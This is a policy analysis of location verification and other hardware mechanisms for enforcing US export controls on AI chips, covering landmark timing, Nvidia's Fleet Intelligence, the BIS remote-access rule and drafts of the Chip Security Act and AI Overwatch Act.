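The check must first establish which chip is answering the landmark. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and issues a matching certificate. The chip signs messages with the key, and anyone with the certificate can confirm that a signature came from that key, but nobody can produce the signature without the key. This signed proof of identity is called attestation. Nvidia built it into the H100 and later chips so that customers could confirm a GPU is genuine before trusting it with private data. Transformer, citing James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, reports that Nvidia's documentation shows the processors already contain the key needed for location checks.

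The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends back the result. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. If the landmark reused a number, a smuggler could record the chip's first answer and replay it from a computer near the landmark.

Most GPUs cannot run this exchange alone, so the server's CPU passes the messages back and forth, according to an unsigned implementation plan that builds on the IAPS report and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The plan stresses that the CPU must only relay signed messages and never hold a copy of the key. If so, a smuggler gains nothing by putting a relay in Singapore and the chip in China, because the relay cannot answer until the random number has travelled to China and the signature has come back.

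The chip can also start the exchange itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the chip times the landmark's reply and reports only that it is in an allowed area. This protects the owner's privacy better, but the regulator has to trust a clock in the owner's building.

In either version, the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

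Here d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, v is the speed of the signal, and t is the time between sending the number and receiving the signature. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum, and about 200 km in optical fibre.

Suppose the landmark in Singapore receives a valid signature 5 milliseconds after sending its request. The chip can then be at most 750 km away, because light could travel no farther than that and back in the time, or 500 km if the signal went through fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and 26 in fibre. The 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen. It also rules out Sanya, on the island of Hainan, which at about 2,000 km is the nearest Chinese city of any size.

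A chip's owner can lengthen the reply time t by holding the reply back or sending it by a roundabout route, but nobody can make it shorter than the time light needs for the trip. Extra delay widens the circle in which the chip might be, so it can make the chip look farther from the landmark but not nearer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls reply time one-sided evidence because a fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one does not show that it is far away. A smuggler who wants a chip in Shenzhen to pass as being in Malaysia needs a faster reply, so adding delay does not help.

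### Which speed to assume

IAPS gives an example with a landmark in Osaka. It uses one-way times, so its formula doesn't divide by two. A signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to arrive, which puts the chip within 933 km at fibre speed and rules out China. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit grows to 4,848 km. A circle of that radius covers all of Japan and most of China, so the timing can't show which country the chip is in. A regulator would still want to know why the signal takes five times as long as it would from Tokyo, where the chip was sold.

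Whether the check clears a chip that has never left Tokyo depends on the speed used in the formula. At the speed of light, 4.665 milliseconds gives a circle around Osaka with a radius of about 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the landmark could not rule it out and would not clear the chip. IAPS applied the light-speed limit to real network timings and thought such failures might occur more than half the time.

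Assuming that signals travel at fibre speed when converting reply times into distances confirms the location of more chips that are where their owners say they are, and the check is still hard to cheat. A cheater would have to send the signal much of the way by a faster route, such as a laser link between satellites, and switching it to fibre at each end would add time.

A third approach doesn't rely on the physical limit. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes that landmarks time one another, since their distances are known, and use the results to convert delays into likely distances, following a curve that about 95% of the measured pairs fall under. This gives tighter estimates because ordinary internet traffic rarely gets close to the speed of light in fibre, but it assumes that the chip's connection is ordinary. Traffic on a private fibre line avoids the usual detours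 and queues, so a chip at the end of one could look nearer than it is. The claim that nobody can make a chip look nearer is therefore strictly true only if the regulator uses a physical limit, and some of the published accuracy figures come from methods that don't use one.

### Several landmarks and what they achieve

If a chip replies to several landmarks, a regulator can draw a circle around each one, and the chip has to be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes statistical methods that use all the measurements together to find the chip's most likely location.

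A smuggling check may need only one reply, if its timing places the chip within a circle that excludes China. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur has a poor connection to Singapore and takes 22 milliseconds to reply to a landmark there. At fibre speed, the chip could be up to 2,200 km from Singapore, and Hainan is within that range. If the same chip replies to a landmark in Jakarta in 24 milliseconds, it is within 2,400 km of Jakarta. Hainan is about 2,700 km from Jakarta, so the second reply rules out China even though it was slower.

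The number of landmarks needed therefore depends on geography. IAPS thinks several landmarks would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from most restricted countries. In East Asia and parts of Southeast Asia, one landmark might cover only a single city or subregion.

IAPS puts the accuracy of location checks at about 10 km to 1,000 km depending on the method, with the best results where landmarks are plentiful. The unsigned plan cites one experiment that located computers in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another with similar precision in the United States using 450. Those experiments tested ordinary network nodes, not AI chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* could place a B200 to within 79 km where landmarks were close together, but a V100, an older Nvidia chip, only to within 298 km where the nearest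 honest landmark was farther away.

An error of 100 km is small enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen, but too large to tell which of two data centres in Johor it is in. The European and American results may also overstate the method's accuracy, since the places where smuggling is most likely have different networks. The unsigned plan says that accuracy in permitted countries still needs testing.

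### Sites near a border

A chip's location is hardest to check near a country where the chip must not be. A reply rules out a place only if it takes less than 2 × distance ÷ signal speed, where distance is measured from the landmark to that place.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Longest reply, at fibre speed | Longest reply, at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Sanya | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
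| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

A data centre in Seoul should usually be able to reply to a landmark in the same city within 6 milliseconds. A limit of 1 millisecond for Gdansk leaves almost no time for the detours and switching in normal traffic. The reply time t also includes the time the chip takes to compute the signature, so each millisecond of computing adds 100 km to the circle's radius at fibre speed.

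More landmarks near the border help, and the unsigned plan proposes dense coverage of Taiwan and South Korea. It also suggests that data centres in such places could install an antenna to receive authenticated satellite signals, which are much harder to fake than ordinary GPS. Europe's Galileo system already broadcasts these signals. Installing an antenna would require the owner's cooperation, though, and at some sites an inspector's visit might be simpler.

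### Slow networks

Internet traffic does not follow straight lines. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500 km. Some delays have little to do with distance. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far.

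Congestion can only add time, so the landmark sends around 20 messages in a row and keeps the fastest reply, which removes some of the delay. Under the unsigned plan, a chip would be flagged only if suspicious readings continued over hours or days. The next steps would be to examine the path the messages took and ask the internet provider about its network.

Some chips that are where they should be would still reply too slowly every time. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that if the area where a chip could be is too large, or might include an adversary's territory, the company should have to alert the authorities. This rule would flag smugglers who add delay on purpose, but it would also flag every owner with a bad connection, and IAPS doubts that a regulator could easily tell them apart. If a million chips were abroad and 1% of them kept failing,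 BIS would have 10,000 alerts to investigate, more than five times the number of end-use checks it made in fiscal 2025. Many alerts would probably come from the same buildings, where thousands of GPUs share a connection, so a regulator could resolve them together by adding one landmark or talking to one provider.

### Chips kept offline

The check can't locate a chip that doesn't reply to a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that it works only once a chip is running in a data centre with a network connection, so it would miss diversion during shipping or storage. It would not have located the 2,400 H100s that a smuggler in Malaysia rented space to hold for a few weeks while they were stored there. A company in China could also avoid the check by running the chips on a private network with no outside connection, since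 training an AI model does not require the internet once the data is on site.

Regulators would have to attach some consequence to a chip's failure to report. They could set a deadline for a new chip's first report and a maximum gap between later reports. Owners would need a way to declare that they had sold a chip or taken it out of service, and the unsigned plan includes one.

Some chips would stop replying because they had broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a company with 100,000 GPUs would lose about 450 a year. Officials would waste a lot of time if they investigated every chip that didn't reply, but an entire order of several thousand that never reported would be difficult to explain as a hardware problem.

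An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a different check, in which neighbouring systems constantly confirm that they can reach one another. This would show that the systems are still together, but not where they are. A smuggler would have to move the whole group, because a few machines taken out of a large data centre would show up as missing.

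### A stolen key

If someone extracts a chip's secret key, an ordinary computer in Singapore can sign replies in the chip's place while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The landmark would receive a fast reply with a valid signature. This is the only failure that makes a chip look closer than it is even under the light-speed limit, and repeating the measurement would not expose it.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might extract these keys. They propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* also combines a physical fingerprint with reply times, so that it can cover rented chips that offer no attestation. A small test with cooperative machines doesn't show that fingerprints would work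 reliably across a million GPUs, or against somebody trying to imitate one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would instead put stronger physical protection around the key, which would require a new hardware design and wouldn't help with chips already sold.

Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler hiding thousands of chips would have to extract thousands of keys, unless a single flaw exposed them all.

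### Who could defeat the check

Besides stealing keys, an adversary could delay replies to some landmarks but not others, use unusually fast private lines, or take control of landmarks. IAPS cites one experiment in which selective delays shifted an estimated position by up to 1,000 km, and another in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted it by about 700 km. Both results apply to methods that estimate a position from all the replies. A physical distance limit from one honest landmark would still hold under selective delays, because added delay can only widen the circle of possible locations. Placing landmarks outside the adversary's territory would partly protect against an adversary taking control of them, and the unsigned plan also uses a calculation that tolerates some dishonest landmarks.

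IAPS uses a CNAS classification that sorts adversaries by how much they will spend and how much they mind being caught. A shell company that wants to keep ordering chips would spend a fair amount but try to stay hidden. IAPS expects even an imperfect check to deter most such adversaries, because they would have to fake a consistent location for every chip at all times. A government that didn't mind being discovered could probably beat the check, though it would have to build and maintain the tools to do so.

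Lohn (2026), who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a similar view in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US congressional commission. He accepted that location checks have downsides and that people may get around them, but thought some sacrifices were probably worthwhile because the chips are so valuable.

### The H100 demonstration and the cost

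In 2025, Transformer reported that the method had been successfully demonstrated on H100 AI chips, using landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. Avellar and Grunewald describe the H100 prototype as rudimentary. Neither account says how many chips took part, how precise the results were or whether anybody tried to fool the system. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can answer a landmark server without new hardware, but it provides very little evidence of how well the method would work against smugglers.

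Renting landmarks from a cloud company would save time and money, as Transformer notes. But it may make the location estimate somewhat less precise. The unsigned plan favours data centres with direct links to the chip owners' internet providers, because a large company's private network can add delay to messages that pass through it.

Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a full network would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald give the same annual range and put the firmware work at under $1 million. They credit these figures to the 2024 IAPS report, but that report's numbers are much lower. It estimates that the scheme would need several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million over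 several years. At those rates, running 50 landmarks would cost $100,000 to $325,000 a year.

The larger estimate looks safer for precision of about 100 km, since the experiments that achieved it needed 80 landmarks for Europe and 450 for the United States. A network that only had to distinguish Southeast Asia from China could be much smaller. Even $12.5 million is about a tenth of BIS's 2026 enforcement budget, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers set up the landmarks. None of these totals includes investigators to follow up the results, who might well cost more than the servers.

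Avellar and Grunewald think the system could be ready in about a year, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months for the chip side. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chipmakers would write the firmware, and BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to run a check against the nearest landmark. The owner would have to let the messages through the data centre's firewall, which normally blocks unexpected traffic from outside.

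### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has started with a free service, Fleet Intelligence, rather than a mandatory firmware update. It introduced the service in 2025 for companies that run large numbers of its GPUs. The customer installs an agent, a small background program, on each server to collect readings about the GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists three uses that Nvidia advertised in May 2026. Owners can see all their GPUs around the world in one place, monitor their health, and verify their integrity cryptographically. This last use, called attestation, lets Nvidia confirm that a reading comes from a genuine GPU.

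TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes what appears to be the same software before its release. An Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, which is the landmark method. Customers could choose whether to install it. The feature was to appear first on Blackwell chips, which have more extensive security functions than the older Hopper and Ampere generations, and Nvidia was looking at ways to support those too.

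Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the service, which it described as a way to verify the location and identity of products for export compliance. It said it would also keep visiting customers' sites. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

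Nvidia says the service monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is roughly the scale of Megaspeed's purchases alone, and a tiny share of the Nvidia GPUs in use in approved countries. The GPUs covered so far presumably belong to customers who volunteered, who are the least likely to be hiding anything.

Martin's report of the announcement leaves out important details, including the start date, the accuracy of the location estimate and the penalty for a neocloud that refuses. It is also unclear whether the current version times replies. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described the timing feature as something Nvidia was developing for Blackwell. Until the feature covers older chips, a neocloud could install the agent on its H100s and H200s, and Nvidia would have to infer their location from weaker evidence, such as an internet address.

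### Why a smuggler might not show up

A smuggler's simplest response to Fleet Intelligence is not to install it. Nobody in Shenzhen with a diverted server has a reason to run a program that reports to Nvidia. The missing reports would mean something only if Nvidia could compare them with a list of the chips that each customer ought to have, and it often loses track of machines after resale. (Registers that could supply such a list are a separate proposal.)

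A neocloud could also install the software on most of its machines and leave out the ones it had diverted. Nvidia could discover this if it knew how many machines the neocloud had. An automatic inventory would have shown a gap like the one at Megaspeed sooner, but someone would still have had to find the missing machines.

The agent also runs on a computer that the owner controls. Nvidia has published the agent's code as open source, so buyers who worry about surveillance can check what it collects, but an owner could also alter the code and run the changed copy. A signature from the GPU would still be hard to forge, but a reading that the GPU has not signed is only as reliable as the owner's computer.

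The requirement covers neoclouds, so a shell company could avoid it by describing itself as a manufacturer or a university supplier. Nvidia may define "neocloud" broadly, but its definition will matter as much as the accuracy of the timing.

Even so, the software would have made some known schemes harder. The dummy servers that Super Micro's auditors allegedly counted could not have signed a message. If Super Micro had refused to count any machine that could not prove its identity, the defendants would have needed thousands of working GPUs or thousands of stolen keys. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* similarly argues that software and firmware checks, though easier to fool than protections designed into the hardware, would deter large projects, where the owner would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

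A firmware update from the manufacturer would remove one of the smuggler's options, because the location function would come with the chip instead of depending on a program the customer adds. Owners of chips already in use would still have to install the update. In both versions, the owner can disconnect the machine so that the landmark gets no reply.

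## Chip registers, shut-off functions and limits on remote use

If a chip stops responding to a landmark, only someone who knows it should respond will find that suspicious, and the chip keeps computing whether or not anyone notices. A register of chips and owners would show which chips should respond. Geofences, renewable licences and kill switches can each stop a chip from working. Workload checks examine what a chip is computing, which its location cannot reveal.

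| Mechanism | What it does | New hardware? | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Records each chip's owner and site | No | Could start now; BIS will receive some of the data |
| Geofence | Prevents use outside an allowed area | Not for a basic version | Public demonstration of the location half only |
| Renewable licence | Prevents use once permission runs out | Not for a basic version | Published firmware design |
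| Kill switch | Disables a chip on command | Probably not | Concept |
| Workload check | Detects forbidden kinds of computing | Yes, to withstand a hostile owner | Research |

### A register of chips and owners

Each entry in a register would list a chip's identity number, its owner and the building where it runs, and the owner would have to report selling or scrapping the chip. An H100 or later chip can sign a message with its own key, so an inspector could check the entry against the chip itself. This would be much more reliable than reading the label, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels.

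The evidence on smuggling supports a register better than it does the other mechanisms in this section. With a register, BIS would have known all along how many GPUs Megaspeed was supposed to have, and would have had reason to ask about the roughly 50,000 that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites.

A register cannot find missing chips, and it depends on honest entries after the first sale. A shell company could register its servers truthfully when they arrived and disappear a month later. BIS would then know which chips were missing, but this would mainly help it refuse the next order and recognise the chips if they turned up.

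The November 2026 rule will give BIS part of a register for five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. Suppliers there may ship to American-owned companies without a licence if they send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information, according to WilmerHale. Other buyers need a licence, which also leaves a record. The reports cover the first delivery, and BIS would still have to turn them into a list that inspectors could use.

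### Geofences and expiring licences

A geofence restricts a chip that fails a location check. The chip exchanges timed messages with a landmark, and its firmware slows or stops it unless the result shows that it is inside an allowed area. This requires no decision by BIS, which is attractive because 17 months passed between the agency's visit and the listing in the Megaspeed case.

But owners would then bear the losses from errors. If 1% of a million chips kept failing the check because of poor connections, 10,000 GPUs would stand idle. They would be worth $230 million at the roughly $23,000 a chip that Hsu paid Lenovo. A regulator would probably have to allow a long grace period, which smugglers would also get.

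Renewable licences do not need a network connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes licensing by firmware update, roughly as follows. A regulator signs a message that names one chip and gives it an allowance of computing. The owner loads the message, by hand if the machine is offline. The chip checks the signature, records that it has used the licence, and counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

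The allowance is measured in operations because an isolated chip has no clock that a regulator can trust. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a licence for 90 days at full speed would cover about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, which would last 180 days at half speed.

The design needs a chip that runs only firmware signed by its maker. The chip must also block older firmware, so that an owner cannot reload a version from before the licensing rule, and have protected memory that keeps a record of used licences through a loss of power. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three features, and the proposal estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year. Someone with physical access to a chip could still attack it, although doing so reliably to thousands of chips might be hard.

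A smuggled GPU that would otherwise work for five years could be worth much less to its buyer if it stops after 90 days, about 5% of its life, and disconnecting it from the network doesn't prevent this. This is the mechanism most likely to lower the price that makes smuggling worthwhile.

Even with better hardware, a shell company in Malaysia could keep requesting licence renewals and forwarding them to Shenzhen. The regulator would keep granting them until a location check or an inspection gave it a reason to refuse, so licences add force to those methods but don't replace them.

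### Kill switches

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. A regulator can do nearly the same by refusing to renew a chip's licence, but a licensed chip stops working unless its licence is renewed, whereas a chip with a kill switch runs until it receives a command to stop.

That makes a kill switch a poor tool against smuggling. A company in China with diverted servers could keep them on a private network, where the command couldn't reach them. The customers easiest to shut off would be honest ones whose machines are online. Evidence of smuggling therefore adds little to the case for kill switches, and the dispute over them centres on the possibility that a government or a hacker might use one on a lawful customer.

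A shut-off command could stop diverted chips that their owner has left connected, perhaps to rent them out. But if BIS knew where those chips were, it could usually act against the owner by other means.

### Checks on what a chip is computing

Under a scheme Shavit proposed in 2023, inspectors would repeat parts of a recorded training run to check that the record matched what the chips had done. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would do the checking inside the machine. A separate "guarantee processor" beside the accelerator would monitor its work and test it against a rule, such as a cap on the total computation in a training run. A sealed enclosure would protect both parts from tampering. The owner could then show a regulator a signed statement that it had kept the rule, without handing over the model or the data.

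"Flexible" means that the rules could change after the sale. The same processor could enforce a geofence, a licence or a limit that nobody has thought of yet. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that buyers and foreign governments can inspect it, which matters a good deal if the rules can change. The design needs new hardware, so it would not affect the H100s and B300s in the court cases.

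RAND's January 2024 paper proposed a cruder control called a fixed set, in which a chip would exchange data at high speed only with a small group of partner chips. A customer could run finished models on such a group but could not easily connect thousands of chips to train a large one. Because the restriction applies to the links between chips, it would not depend on detecting how the chips are being used.

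Detecting what a chip is being used for is difficult. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with software meant to recognise Ethereum mining, a way of earning cryptocurrency, and roughly halve the mining speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit, and mining software later got round similar limits on other cards. An AI developer could put far more effort into disguising a training run than hobbyists put into mining.

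Workload checks are mainly meant to verify limits on AI training, including limits that governments might agree on. Smuggling cases provide very little evidence about these checks, because the charges contain almost no information about what the diverted chips computed.

### A chip in the right place with the wrong customer

Suppose again that a data centre in Johor has a Malaysian owner and rents all of its 500 H100s to one company in Shenzhen. The register entry is correct, the chips are inside the geofence, and the owner can renew its licences without lying. A workload check might detect a training run, but not who ordered it. The owner's customer records could show who did, and the rule BIS issued in November 2026 relies on them.

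BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it. The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two licence requirements. Under one of them, a seller needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. That group consists of China and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Belarus, Cuba and Iran.

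The other depends on the destination. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among pre-approved companies. BIS's summary does not list the Emirates among the new destinations, but the rule restores the 2023 licensing zone, which already included them.

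The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million across all the chips that serve the restricted companies. Crossing it takes about 750 H100s but, by the National Law Review's estimate, only 223 B300s, which would fit in 28 servers. Spreading a customer's computing across several buildings doesn't avoid the limit if a network joins them into one pool, because BIS counts such data centres together.

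BIS also looks beyond the immediate customer. If a Singaporean firm rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the restrictions cover that use, according to Holland & Knight. If the data centre won't reveal who owns or controls its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use.

The requirement also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts renting above the threshold to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Operators who were already doing this have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 was more lenient and let genuine data-centre operators keep using their chips "until further notice".

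Computing used only in commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for online shoppers, is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. A workload check would be a natural way to enforce these limits, but BIS has asked for an online report instead.

A Chinese company can still rent chips inside the United States without triggering the new control because, according to the National Law Review, chips in an American data centre have not been exported. This is an odd gap if the control is meant to keep Chinese developers from training on advanced chips, although American officials can investigate a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor.

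### The older control and the 50% test

The Johor data centre would be below the new threshold of 12 million TPP, because its 500 H100s total about 7.9 million. But BIS now says a control from 2023 covers it anyway.

That control requires a licence for chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. Most readers took this to mean chips that such a company would own or receive. BIS now says the phrase has always covered a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing. The Shenzhen company uses all of the computing in this case, so on this reading a seller who knew about the rental in 2024 needed a licence. BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves.

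If a large neocloud with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the 50% test doesn't apply, because that is only a tenth of the neocloud's capacity. The new control does apply, because the rented chips total 15.8 million TPP.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. BIS had earlier advised that such rentals fell outside its regulations. According to WilmerHale, it had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it statutory power over remote access. The House passed the bill, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), but it has not become law. A data centre challenging the rule could reasonably ask why BIS supported a bill to grant it a power it already claimed to have.

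BIS has a fairly good argument that it can limit remote use of chips sold in the future. It has long controlled exports according to their end use, and a condition on how a buyer uses a chip still applies to the chip itself. The argument is weaker for a foreign operator that bought its chips lawfully, had no dealings with BIS, and now needs permission to accept a customer.

Enforcement may be a bigger problem than the law. A Chinese company that once needed a shell company to buy servers can now use one to rent them. Renting leaves less evidence because there are no unmarked boxes or dummy machines to find. Investigators would have to work from payments, contracts and login records, most of them abroad. An on-chip check could help a little by reporting when one customer was using more than 12 million TPP for a single job, so BIS would know whose ownership to investigate.

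### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may give BIS stronger legal authority. The AI Overwatch Act was introduced in the House in December 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, Kasanmascheff reports. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a Senate version in April 2026 with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators, and got it included in the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

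U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) mainly concerns direct sales to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Its April text divides chips into two classes. BIS would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip, meaning one with a TPP of at least 21,000 or a very high performance density. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, is below that threshold, while the B200 and B300 are far above it. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the threshold drops to 4,800, or lower for dense chips, which would make it harder for Nvidia to design another product for the Chinese market just under the threshold.

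The April text would still allow licences for weaker "covered" chips, including the H200, but it would cancel existing ones and require BIS to refuse new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. After that, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. It would also have to certify that there were "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to keep the buyer from helping the military or intelligence services of a country of concern. Written conditions and inspections might satisfy that wording, but a chip that could prove what it had been computing would satisfy it much better. The certification requirement may be the strongest demand for workload checks in any of the current bills.

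The text would also let a "trusted United States person" send covered chips to most of the world without a licence under the existing chip rules, if it or a subsidiary kept ownership and control of them. Sen. Banks's office (2026) presents this as a way for allies to use the best chips while the United States keeps its leverage. The exemption would favour American cloud companies over a Malaysian neocloud and reduce the risk of resale, but ownership alone would not prevent a trusted company from renting the chips to a Chinese one.

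The version in the December defence package also includes provisions, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her sources said that negotiators had made few changes to the bills. If the final wording gives BIS explicit authority over rented computing power, data-centre operators will lose their best legal argument against the November rule.

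## The Chip Security Act from its introduction to the defence bill

The Chip Security Act, part of the same defence package, deals with smuggling more directly than the AI Overwatch Act does. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. That version would have required a location check on every controlled chip sold abroad, starting within 180 days. The version its House sponsor offered in June 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year and let it accept an inspector's visit or, for some owners, a company's own statement instead of a check on the chip.

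| Version | Deadline | What a chip needs | Methods listed | Reports to BIS | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1705, 8 May 2025 | 180 days | To be "outfitted" with location verification | None listed | Licence holders must report signs of diversion | None |
| Draft substitute, 15 July 2025 | One year | To be "secured by" location verification | Audits, company statements, timed replies, others | As in May 2025 | After a foreign direct product rule; 7 days' notice |
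| Defence-bill amendment, 29 August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that "permits" location verification | As in July 2025 | As in May 2025 | As in July 2025 |
| Committee substitute, 26 March 2026 | One year | A reliable way to verify whether it was illegally diverted | Audits, timed replies, others | Commerce must write a reporting rule | After consulting other departments |
| Defence-bill amendment, 28 June 2026 | One year | As in March, so far as Commerce's own report recommends | Audits, company statements, timed replies, others | Commerce may require them | Three findings; 30 days' notice |
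| Final defence bill | Unpublished on 4 December 2026 | – | – | – | – |

### A location check within 180 days

Cotton's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), came about three weeks after the House committee's report on DeepSeek and three days after Foster told Reuters about his own plan. It would have made Commerce require chips to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export, re-export or transfer. A mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and the bill gave no examples. A generous reading would have included a tracker bolted into the server, but even that reading would not have included inspectors' visits, which are not fitted to chips.

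Anyone with an export licence or other authorisation would also have had to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was not at the place named in the application, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering. This would have left a large gap in 2025, because most buyers in Southeast Asia needed no licence, so there was often no application to check a chip's location against.

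Under the bill, Commerce and the Defense Department would also have spent up to a year studying stronger controls, including checks on what a chip computes and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, which presumably meant slowing or disabling them. If Commerce judged any of these appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years of finishing the study.

The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed on 15 May. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it with seven co-sponsors, making four Republicans and four Democrats in all.

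### A looser text in the summer of 2025

Most of the lasting changes first appeared two months later, in the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). "ANS" stands for an amendment in the nature of a substitute, which replaces a bill's whole text. The draft doubled the deadline to a year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". It also listed examples of acceptable mechanisms, beginning with periodic on-site audits, periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that it could account for all its chips, and the landmark method.

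The draft dropped the study of workload checks and of ways to alter smuggled chips. It exempted products not marketed for AI data centres, and manufacturers such as TSMC that make chips without designing them. A new clause stated that the bill did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or a hardware-based location check. Commerce could waive the requirements only after it had used a foreign direct product rule to extend US controls to foreign chips and found that this had not dealt with competition from those chips.

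Nearly all of these changes suited chipmakers. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The assumption is plausible, though Rehman claims no legal expertise.

Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the previous year's defence bill through the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated 29 August. The amendment weakened the requirement, even though the Financial Times had by then published its smuggling report and the White House its AI Action Plan. A mechanism now only had to permit location verification, not implement it. The draft was also unfinished and still contained a bracketed note reading, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

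The amendment did not become law. Eastland reports that in the same negotiations, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. The act would have given US companies the chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China.

### The Super Micro indictment and the committee vote

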